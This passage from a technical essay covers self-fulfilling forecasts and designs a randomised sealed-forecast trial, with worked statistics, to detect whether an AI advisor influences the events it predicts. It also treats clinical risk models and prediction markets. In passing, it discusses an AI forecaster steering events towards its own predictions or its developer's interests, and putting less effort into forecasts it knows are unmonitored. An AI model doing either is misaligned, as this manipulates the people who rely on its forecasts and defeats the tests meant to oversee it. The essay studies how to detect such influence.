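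This result could help detect influence, since it implies that a model that changes outcomes should lose its calibration, but the proof relies on there being two groups with different forecasts. Suppose the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours include 50 whom radiotherapy helps, raising their survival from 30% to 50%, and 50 whom it harms, lowering theirs from 70% to 50%. With treatment, 50 of the 100 survive. Without it, 15 of the first kind and 35 of the second survive, so the total is still 50. The model stays perfectly calibrated, although withdrawing treatment causes ten more deaths among the first kind and ten fewer among the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work the question of harm to subgroups that the model can't distinguish.

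### How retraining restores calibration

A more common way to keep a model calibrated is to retrain it. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, many researchers recommend updating a model when its performance changes. In the radiotherapy example, retraining the model on the new records lowers the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 30%. Both forecasts are below the treatment threshold, so the patients' treatment doesn't change. The model is now perfectly calibrated and has a better AUC and Brier score than it had at the start, but in every 200 patients, 20 still die who would have lived under the old policy.

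Some models may be in this position from the beginning. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prediction models learn from records that include patients who have already had the treatment the model is supposed to help doctors decide on. If doctors were already withholding the treatment from patients they thought would do badly, the model will learn that such patients do badly.

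*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. In the example, this would keep the forecast for fast-growing tumours near 50%, but only by relying on old records, which would be out of date if radiotherapy had improved since. The article also suggests looking for patients whose doctors had no access to the AI's prediction, or treated them despite a poor one. Such patients would be very informative if doctors didn't choose to treat them because they looked healthier than the model's data showed.

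### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

The retrained model gives a self-consistent forecast, one that is correct once doctors have acted on it. For fast-growing tumours, the reaction function f(p) is 50% when the forecast p is above the 60% threshold and 30% otherwise, so 30% is the only self-consistent forecast. If the centre had set its threshold at 40%, both 30% and 50% would be self-consistent. With a forecast of 50%, doctors would treat these patients and half would survive. With a forecast of 30%, doctors would leave them untreated and 30% would survive. Either forecast would pass a calibration check.

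Economists asked long ago whether a correct public forecast always exists, since people might react to any announcement in a way that falsifies it. A forecast of higher prices, for instance, may lead firms to produce more, which keeps prices down. Perdomo credits the first proofs that one can exist to two papers of 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, who was writing about elections. They used a fixed-point theorem from topology. For a single probability, the argument is short:

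1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the gap between the true probability after the announcement and the probability announced.
2. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which can't be negative. At p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive.
3. If f is continuous, so is g. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere in between.
4. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is correct.

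This works even when people react against the forecast. Suppose 40% of a group of patients go into septic shock without antibiotics and 10% with them, and doctors treat a share of the group equal to the forecast p. The true risk is then f(p) = 0.4 − 0.3p. A model trained on untreated patients would forecast 40%, and the true risk would fall to 28%. But a forecast of about 31% would be correct, because doctors would treat just enough patients to bring the risk down to about 31%.

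If doctors instead treat everyone whose forecast is above 20%, the risk is 10% after a forecast above 20% and 40% after any other. No single forecast is correct, as with the Covid forecast that triggered social distancing, and a hospital that kept retraining its model would switch back and forth between forecasting 10% and 40%. Medical guidelines often use thresholds, so continuity is a real restriction. There are other obstacles in economics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

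Perdomo removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. In the sepsis example, the model could forecast 20% for a random third of the patients and 20.1% for the rest. Doctors would leave the first group untreated and treat the second, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would go into shock. Overall, 20% would go into shock, so the model would pass a calibration check that groups such similar forecasts together.

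The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists but not how to find one. Perdomo's forecaster learns to be calibrated without knowing the reaction function. One suitable method keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to errors on similar cases with similar forecasts. For each new case, it looks for the forecast that makes this total zero, so that errors in one direction can't build up. After n cases, the forecaster has n slightly different rules, and it picks one at random for each later forecast. The guaranteed limit on its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many cases halve it. This rate is about the best possible even for events that don't react to forecasts.

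Calibration of this kind may be of little use to patients. In the sepsis example, doctors withhold antibiotics from a third of the patients because of a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. If the model forecast a 21% risk for everyone, all the patients would get antibiotics and only half as many would go into shock. The forecast would be badly calibrated, since the true risk would be 10%, but its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.10.

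Perdomo's own example resembles the advisor that turned every contest into a toss-up. The chance of an event is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A calibrated forecaster has to stay very close to 0.5 and gets a Brier score of about 0.25, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would score 0.01, because the outcome would then almost always match the forecast. A forecaster rewarded for a low Brier score therefore has a reason to push events towards certainty. Perdomo thinks good forecasters should use their influence, but whether that is desirable surely depends on which outcome they push towards.

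### What this means for comparing two records

The radiotherapy example contains its own control outcome. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival with a slow-growing tumour, so the forecast can't either, but it can affect survival with a fast-growing tumour. After retraining, the model is perfectly calibrated on both outcomes and has a Brier score of 0.21 on each, so a tester who compared the two records would find no difference. Before deployment, when the model had no influence, the scores were 0.21 for slow-growing tumours and 0.25 for fast-growing ones, so the model's influence removed the difference that the tester was looking for.

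Resolution is more revealing here. Across all 200 patients, it rose from 0.01 to 0.04 when the centre began to act on the forecasts. But a tester needs records from before deployment to see the rise, and resolution can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a new blood test that helps the model distinguish between patients. A rise is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove influence.

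Seeing how the same kind of patient fares when nobody acts on the forecast would settle the matter. Suppose a second centre still treated everyone, ran the retrained model and kept its forecasts sealed. The model would forecast 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, but 50% of those patients would survive. Checking calibration there would reveal the problem, which the same check misses at the first centre, as long as the two centres had similar patients and gave similar care. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a forecaster even when nobody can explain its success. A record of published forecasts justifies that trust only if the forecasts would also have been accurate had they not been published.

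### How hospitals can monitor a model that doctors act on

Hospitals also need to know when a model has gone out of date, which is harder to tell when the model influences treatment. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses TREWS, a warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Research on TREWS found that it reduced deaths in hospital by making doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients. But once a patient has had antibiotics, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

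A simple solution is to check the forecasts only against patients who received standard care. These patients mostly had low forecasts, so their overall error rate is a poor measure of the model's accuracy for patients with high forecasts, who matter most. Feng and colleagues therefore compare forecasts with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. They prove that a hospital can then ignore the model's influence if either of two conditions holds.

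The first condition is that, among patients with the same forecast, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have done untreated. For example, if 100 patients have a forecast 30% risk of shock and doctors treat 60 of them, about 12 of the other 40 should go into shock. The condition fails if doctors can see that some patients are sicker than their forecasts suggest and treat those. Perhaps only 6 of the remaining 40, or 15%, then go into shock, and a good model seems to overestimate the risk. A weaker version of the condition lets doctors also use other information, as long as the hospital records it and takes it into account.

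The second condition allows doctors to use information that nobody records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. If the rate of shock among those untreated patients later rises from 15% to 25%, the hospital can infer that the underlying risk has gone up by ten percentage points, but it can't infer from these patients whether the original 30% was right. The hospital can therefore detect that a model has got worse, but not that it was influencing outcomes from the start.

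Feng and colleagues add up the model's errors since each date on which it might have gone wrong, and take the largest total. They raise an alarm when this total passes a limit, which they set by simulating how large the total would get by chance. In simulations where the model's forecasts had become worst for high-risk patients, the alarm generally came later when doctors trusted the model more, because they left fewer of these patients untreated, which provided less evidence about the model's accuracy. A rival method, which gives extra weight to the few untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, detected nothing when trust was high.

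Feng and colleagues also tried their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained the model on data from before the pandemic and began monitoring it in December 2019, and the alarm sounded in late 2020. They suggest several possible reasons: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and Covid-19 had affected many people's health. They couldn't tell from the alarm which was responsible. When they retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, there was no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Nothing suggests that this model harmed anyone, but the harmful radiotherapy model would also show good calibration and a rising AUC after retraining. Fybish and Susnjak list a method called CB-PDD that is meant to distinguish changes in the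 data caused by the model itself from changes with other causes, which is closer to what a tester of forecasts needs.

An earlier paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), uses simulations to compare six ways of monitoring a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. The six combine three standards of performance with two kinds of data: ordinary records, and records from patients whom the hospital assigned at random to a follow-up appointment or none. A naive method that ignored the model's influence was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other cases. Randomising the follow-up appointments helped only sometimes, because it left fewer patients without an appointment and so made changes in that group harder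 to detect.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge several limits of these methods. A hospital can't use ordinary records to verify the assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat. The methods that reweight patients also need some patients at every level of risk to go untreated, which is less likely the more accurate the model is. A forecast can also affect the outcome other than through treatment. For example, a hospital may be readier to readmit someone from the emergency department because the model once rated them high-risk, so the forecast helps to define the event it predicts. Feng and colleagues monitor how well the model forecasts, and they note that measuring its effect on patients would require a different kind of randomisation.

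van Amsterdam and colleagues consider that effect the more important thing to measure. They criticise American and European regulators for guidance on monitoring that concentrates on predictive performance. Comparing patients' survival before and after deployment would be an improvement, but other policies may change at the same time. The best evidence, in their view, would come from a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and then compares how their patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would find that 60% of patients survived under doctors without the model and 50% under doctors with it.

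## A worked trial of an AI advisor and its statistics

A tester could randomise an AI advisor's forecasts much as a hospital could randomise which doctors get a prognostic model. In a hypothetical trial with round numbers, an advisor forecasts 1,000 control outcomes, such as whether tomorrow's high in various cities will pass 20°C, and 1,000 influenceable outcomes, such as whether various companies will miss a debt payment. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to half of the control outcomes and 0.7 to the other half. For the influenceable outcomes, it assigns 0.2 to half and 0.8 to the other half.

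### Publishing every forecast

In the naive version, the advisor publishes all its forecasts, and the events happen at exactly the announced rates. A calibrated forecast of p has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), so the control questions score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the influenceable ones 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gap of 0.05 is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

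But the influenceable questions may be easier. Or perhaps the events the advisor rates likely would have a 70% chance if nobody heard the forecast, and announcing it raises that to 80%. The record would be the same either way, so collecting more questions wouldn't show which explanation is right. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a model's prediction is a fixed function of the facts it has about a case, then in general no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of those facts, because cases with the same facts always get the same prediction. Some randomness in the predictions removes the problem.

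### Sealing half of the forecasts

The tester can supply the randomness by choosing which forecasts people see:

1. The advisor gives all 2,000 forecasts without knowing which ones the tester will publish.
2. A random number generator picks 500 forecasts in each group for sealing, and the tester publishes the rest.
3. Later, somebody who has seen neither the forecasts nor the list of sealed questions decides which events happened.
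4. The tester scores the four sets of 500 separately.

Suppose the advisor does influence events. Published forecasts of 0.8 still come true 80% of the time, but sealed forecasts of 0.8 come true only 70% of the time. Events rated 0.2 happen 20% of the time when the forecast is published and 30% when it is sealed. A sealed forecast of 0.8 then has an average score of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22.

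| Questions | Published | Sealed | Sealed minus published (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 (0.012) |
| Influenceable | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.06 (0.016) |
| Difference between the gaps | | | 0.06 (0.020) |

The advisor's forecasts looked perfectly calibrated to the people who read them, but the forecasts nobody read were overconfident. If the forecasts people read had scored 0.16 only because the influenceable questions were easier, the sealed forecasts on those questions would have scored 0.16 too.

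The standard errors depend on how much the scores vary from question to question. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 for the published forecasts and 0.27 for the sealed ones. The standard deviation for the control questions is 0.18. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is √((0.24² + 0.27² + 0.18² + 0.18²)/500), or about 0.02. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10, so the trial detects the influence but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

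A shortcut helps with later calculations. A forecast of p scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and the difference between the two is 2p − 1. So for questions with the same forecast,

sealed score − published score = (2p − 1) × (published frequency − sealed frequency).

For forecasts of 0.8, this is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.06.

The developer's training method affects which of the two records looks miscalibrated. Suppose the reaction function for the likely events is f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, so that an announcement of 0.8 comes true 80% of the time. An advisor trained on published forecasts would settle on 0.8, as in the table, while one trained only on sealed forecasts would forecast 0.7. The second advisor's sealed forecasts would be calibrated, but its published ones would come true 75% of the time. The gap in Brier scores between the two records would also shrink from 0.06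 to 0.02, even though people react in the same way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed training of this second kind to remove an AI system's incentive to manipulate its readers. They demonstrated it with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company made its usual profit. If the prediction was published, the company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a usual profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 made 7.8. The network learned only from the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published predictions.

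### A real trial, and the cost of sealing

Medical researchers have run a trial much like this one, without the control questions. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that estimates hospital patients' risk of death from recordings of their heartbeat. The trial covered 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the doctors received a warning if the system rated the patient high-risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, so the warnings were in effect self-defeating forecasts, which made the deaths they predicted less likely. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk recordings. Those whose doctors were warned had a 31% lower death rate than those whose doctors were not, and also received more intensive care.

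*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that this trial randomised individual patients. A doctor could therefore have patients in both groups, and a warning about one may have made the doctor more alert to similar signs in another. That would make the measured effect too small. A trial of an advisor has a similar problem if people who can't see a sealed forecast ask another AI system instead.

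Sealing can also deprive people of useful forecasts. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) discuss a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. To keep the score accurate when a hospital retrains it, they propose withholding it from a random group of patients, some of whom will miss out on aspirin they need. They say it isn't enough to study patients who had a score but no treatment. They argue that withholding the score from some patients is often more ethical, because otherwise every patient eventually gets an inaccurate one. Under their assumptions, if the group's size is well chosen, the total harm grows only as the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients means about four times the harm.

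### What the controls add

With random sealing, the gap on influenceable questions measures influence by itself. That gap is 3.7 standard errors from zero, while the difference between the two gaps is only 3.0 standard errors from zero, because subtracting the control gap adds the random error from the control questions. The controls are now mainly useful for checking that the trial ran as planned.

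If the developer's staff quietly swap doubtful forecasts into the sealed set, the published temperature forecasts will be more accurate than the sealed ones. The same will happen if the advisor finds out which forecasts are sealed and puts less effort into them, or if an editor holds the published forecasts for a day and lets the advisor update them.

The controls would not reveal a leak of sealed forecasts to traders, because traders can push a company towards default but can't affect the temperature. If they acted on a sealed forecast, the sealed record would look more like the published one, which would hide the influence of publishing. The tester therefore needs a log of who had access to the sealed forecasts. The control check is also not very sensitive. With 500 questions per cell, it would miss a flaw of 0.02 more often than it caught one.

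Controls can also reveal bias in how people record outcomes. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, explain that even in a randomised trial, people who know which patients got the treatment may look for outcomes differently in the two groups. In the advisor's trial, somebody who has read a published forecast of 80% may record a doubtful case as a yes. A control can reveal this bias only if recording its outcome takes as much judgement. Reading a thermometer takes almost none, so a better control would be whether an official report that is already printed but not yet released blames a minister, since somebody has to interpret the wording.

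Even then, subtracting the control gap may not remove all of the bias. Suppose one question in ten is doubtful, and the judge always decides those in favour of the published forecast. If 70% of the likely events really happen, 73% will be recorded as happening. By the formula above, this creates a false gap of 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 on the influenceable questions, but only 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 on the controls, because their forecasts are less extreme. Comparing frequencies rather than Brier scores avoids this problem, since the bias is three percentage points in both groups.

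### Differences between the questions

Sealing forecasts at random makes published and sealed questions similar on average, but weather questions still differ from questions about companies. Those differences can mislead a tester who compares weather and company forecasts directly, and some problems can also distort the comparison between published and sealed forecasts.

Difficulty is the most obvious difference. A tester might try to allow for it by comparing the advisor with a crowd of human forecasters, who also do worse on harder questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, score AI models by how far they beat the crowd, which suits their purpose of studying leaked answers. Here it would hide most of the influence, because the events that the advisor brings about improve the crowd's score too. Suppose the crowd forecasts 0.7 whenever the advisor forecasts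 0.8. On published questions the crowd scores 0.17 and the advisor 0.16, and on sealed questions they score 0.21 and 0.22. The advisor's own scores differ by 0.06, but its lead over the crowd goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a difference of only 0.02. It is safer to collect the crowd's forecasts before publication, use them to sort questions into bands of similar difficulty, and compare published with sealed forecasts within each band.

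Base rates can differ even among questions from a single source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, only 29% of which resolved "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect on the Brier score with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. Perfect foresight about the rare events lowers the overall score only from 0.149 to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the other questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to about 0.10. The tester should therefore compare questions with similar base rates, and estimate those rates from sealed questions, since publication may have changed the outcomes of the others.

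Forecasting next week is usually easier than forecasting next year, and a longer horizon also gives people more time to react. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading AI models' performance on older and newer questions, all about events after the models' training data ended. Four of the five did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061, about the size of the influence in the hypothetical trial. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models' fresher knowledge of the period just after training. The remedy is to give both groups the same mix of lead times and calendar months.

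The advisor may also have better data on one subject than on the other. This difference can't explain a gap between published and sealed forecasts unless the data arrive after the sealing. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents gather evidence on each question in October 2025 and gave the stored evidence to the forecasting models, including a model released later. A tester could store the evidence for every question, have the advisor forecast each one once, and only then draw the set of forecasts to seal.

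Existing expert forecasts cause a subtler problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI system can match human forecasters by looking up the odds on a prediction market. If the advisor gives 80% because a public market is at 80%, sealing its forecast conceals nothing, and people will react to the market's number anyway. The trial would then correctly find that the advisor adds no influence, even though the market's forecast may still be affecting events. A tester who records the market's odds alongside each forecast can separately analyse the questions on which the advisor disagrees with the market.

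The choice of questions limits how far the result applies. In an early version of ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database on armed conflict. Questions can also drop out in a biased way. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". If publishing a forecast hastens an event, questions with published forecasts will resolve early more often than those with sealed forecasts. The tester can prevent this bias by setting a closing date for every question in advance and scoring all of them on that date.

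Some questions have to be cancelled because they turn out to have no clear answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that this was true of about 4% of their questions, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and that their automated system gave the wrong result about 5% of the time. If 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, the 80% and 70% in the trial become 77% and 68%, and the gap shrinks by a tenth, from 0.06 to 0.054. Random mistakes therefore make the influence look slightly smaller than it is. Mistakes that favour published forecasts are more dangerous. To avoid them, somebody who doesn't know which questions were published should decide both the outcomes and the cancellations.

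Answers that leak into an AI system's training data matter only if the tester uses past events. A new forecast can't influence the outcome of a past event, but the system may have learned that outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that interpret central banks' statements, found that modern models have memorized economic outcomes from after the date of the text they are given. In the trial, a leak that improved the sealed scores by 0.06 would exactly cancel the influence's effect on the comparison.

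Even a faint memory of the answer would help the advisor. If it would give 0.7 without any memory to an event that did happen, its score would be 0.09. Moving halfway to certainty, to 0.85, cuts the score to 0.0225, which is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't show how much leaked answers have helped, however many questions there are. They suggest checking whether performance jumps at the date when the training data end, or comparing the change in the model's scores across that date with the change for a similar model that can't have seen the answers. Asking only about future events is simpler, and the trial has to do this anyway for its published forecasts.

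### Choosing a measure

The Brier gap misses some kinds of influence. When the forecast is 0.5, the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the gap is zero however strongly the announcement affects the event. Influence that always pushes in one direction can also cancel out in the average. If publicity makes every event ten percentage points more likely, the gap is 0.06 for forecasts of 0.8 and −0.06 for forecasts of 0.2, so these two gaps average to zero.

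For rare events, the sign of the difference in Brier scores can mislead. Suppose an advisor publishes a 4% risk of failure for each of many banks, and this raises the true risk from 2% to 4%. The published forecasts are calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.038, worse than the 0.020 for sealed forecasts. They therefore look self-defeating, even though publishing them raised the failure rate to the level they predicted. The tester should also compare how often events happen after published and sealed forecasts that gave the same probability.

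Influence makes the sealed forecasts miscalibrated, but the usual measure of calibration can show error even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and averages the distance between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The frequency in a bin is partly luck, and the distance counts luck in either direction as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 and 15 equal-width bins, and the method gave large errors. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

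This bias can look like influence, because a tester who wants to limit the drawbacks of sealing will seal fewer forecasts than they publish. Suppose there is no influence, and the tester publishes 450 calibrated forecasts and seals 50, with each set split evenly between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. The observed frequency will miss the forecast by about 2 percentage points on average in each published bin of 225, and by about 6 in each sealed bin of 25. The sealed record will look three times as badly calibrated only because it is smaller.

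Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is smaller when each bin holds the same number of forecasts, and they recommend an estimator that subtracts the expected contribution of luck. For squared errors, it subtracts y(1 − y)/(n − 1) from each bin's error, where n is the number of forecasts in the bin and y is the observed frequency. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds a confidence interval on a similar correction. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits the pattern of miscalibration on one part of the data and measures it on another, where a poor fit can only lower the estimate. The average Brier score doesn't have this bias, so the tester can compare it across samples of different sizes.

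Chance may also give the published and sealed sets different mixes of forecasts. Suppose an advisor's forecasts are all either 0.5 or 0.9, are perfectly calibrated, and don't influence outcomes. If 60% of the published forecasts are 0.5 but only 40% of the sealed ones are, the published set will score 0.186 and the sealed set 0.154. The tester can match each published forecast with a sealed one of about the same probability, or reweight both sets so that each kind of forecast counts for half, which makes both scores 0.17.

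Matching on the forecast is safe when comparing published with sealed forecasts, because the advisor made them before the draw. It is riskier when comparing control with influenceable questions. An advisor may forecast 0.9 more often on influenceable questions because its announcements come true, and matching would then remove part of the influence the tester wants to measure.

### Outcomes that move together

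The standard error of 0.02 assumes that the questions are independent, but many won't be. A banking crisis can make several companies miss debt payments at once, and one warm front can raise temperatures in thirty cities. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, for each of a hundred cardinals, whether he will become pope. One event settles all hundred questions. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who knows more and gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, looks miscalibrated because 20% of those five forecasts come true.

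*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites the standard formula for the effect of such grouping. If each group contains n questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + ρ(n − 1). Suppose each cell's 500 questions come from 50 events with ten questions each, and the correlation is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the 500 questions carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.033, and an observed difference of 0.06 is no longer statistically significant. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a language-model reading test with many questions about each passage.

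It is safer to publish or seal all the forecasts about an event together than to publish some and seal the others. Splitting them might cancel out the shared luck, but a published forecast about one company can also affect another in the same industry, whose forecast is sealed. If the forecasts are kept together, the analysis must treat the event, not the question, as the unit.

One way to do this is a block bootstrap. A computer draws 50 events at random, with replacement, from the 50 in each cell, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the questions about each event it draws and recalculates the difference between the gaps. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

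This works poorly with few events. *GYROval* mentions about 50 groups as a common minimum, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate can have one of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence interval formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

### Checking the results as they arrive

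The outcomes of a forecasting trial arrive over months, and a tester will want to stop early if the advisor is doing harm. Ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checks. If the tester checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to avoid the problem. We can think of e-values as winnings from bets against the advisor. In a simple version for sealed forecasts of 0.8, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 each time the event happens and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 each time it doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the bet is fair, since 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks it.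 If the events happen 70% of the time, the stake typically takes a little over 100 forecasts to reach 20.

That would show that the sealed forecasts are overconfident, but not that publication causes the difference. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides confidence intervals for the average difference between two forecasters' Brier scores that stay valid however often someone checks them. The tester could pair similar questions, publish one forecast from each pair at random, and use these intervals to track the difference in scores. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, and small differences take a long time to detect. The paper compares the baseball forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 games, and the odds were clearly ahead only from about the 10,000th game.

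### How many questions the trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a given Brier difference at the 5% significance level, the number of questions in each arm must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The results of Bosse and colleagues imply a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.23, so 0.25 is a slightly cautious value. A difference of 0.02 then requires 7.84 × 2 × 0.0625 / 0.0004 = 2,450 questions per arm. Comparing two gaps doubles the variance, so it takes 4,900 in each of the four cells.

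| Brier difference to detect | Published against sealed, per arm | Difference between gaps, per cell | Difference between gaps, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 270 | 540 | 2,200 |
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.01 | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |

These numbers are for independent questions. With the grouping described above, the 4,900 questions needed per cell become about 13,700. Sealing only one forecast in ten, so that readers can see more of them, requires almost three times as many questions in total as sealing half. Bosse and colleagues report that a person with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to check the answer to each question, so checking 19,600 questions would take more than two years of full-time work.

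Some subjects will never supply enough questions. *Reading or Remembering?* concludes that a macroeconomic series is too short for comparing forecast accuracy with and without a suspect model. A country that publishes its growth rate every quarter provides only 40 outcomes in ten years.

If the trial with 500 questions per cell found a difference of zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.04. For forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, that interval would rule out an average shift of more than about seven percentage points towards the forecasts. With 4,900 questions per cell, the limit would be a little over two points.

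A null result would not rule out influence that makes some forecasts come true and prevents others from doing so, because the two effects can cancel out. It also would not rule out influence that reaches published and sealed questions equally, as when a few alarming forecasts make lenders nervous about every company. And it would be very weak evidence against influence on a handful of important questions. Suppose the advisor affects only one influenceable question in a hundred, but on those questions, events it publicly forecasts at 0.8 always happen instead of happening 70% of the time, and events it publicly forecasts at 0.2 never happen instead of happening 30% of the time. The average gap is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0018, and detecting it would take about 600,000 questions per cell. A tester who suspects that an advisor steers only the outcomes its developer cares about should list those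 questions in advance and test them separately.

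## Prediction markets: temperatures compared with politics and company announcements

Nobody can seal half the prices on a prediction market, because traders have to see a price before they can trade at it. But these markets have probably produced the largest public record of forecasts on both control and influenceable outcomes. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance can expect to gain by buying the contract for less than 70 cents or selling it for more, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a forecast of 70%. The two largest markets are Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US government, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Both offer contracts on tomorrow's temperature, elections, and what a chief executive will say to investors. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political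 Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and March 2026, on which people wagered $54.4 billion.

### Forecasting the temperature

Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi prices to measure how well traders forecast a control outcome. The data cover seven American cities and 7,590 city-days. Kalshi divides the possible highs into ranges, such as 82–83°F, and lists a contract on each. Crosier multiplied the midpoint of each range by the price of its contract and added the results to get a single forecast. Crosier then compared this forecast with six public ones. The best of the six was the National Blend of Models, in which the US National Weather Service combines several weather models and corrects their known errors.

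After the first hour of trading, on the morning before the day being forecast, the market's root-mean-square error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the Blend's 2.70°F. By the Blend's last update on the day itself, the market's error had fallen to 1.88°F and the Blend's to 2.12°F. The market was more accurate than the Blend in every city except Miami, where tropical air keeps the temperature steady and the Blend's error was already only 1.6°F. The market's advantage was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when forecasters have to time the arrival of cold fronts.

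Bets don't affect the temperature, so the market's lead must come from better use of information. Much of that information was public. When Crosier combined the six public forecasts, with weights fitted to earlier days, the market beat the combination by only 3% to 4%.

Crosier also found that the Blend moved towards the market's forecast about four times as far as the market moved towards the Blend's. Weather models don't use betting odds, so this pattern suggests only that traders got the information first. If a central bank's announced plans for interest rates had moved towards a market's forecast in the same way, a tester might have suspected that the bank was following the market.

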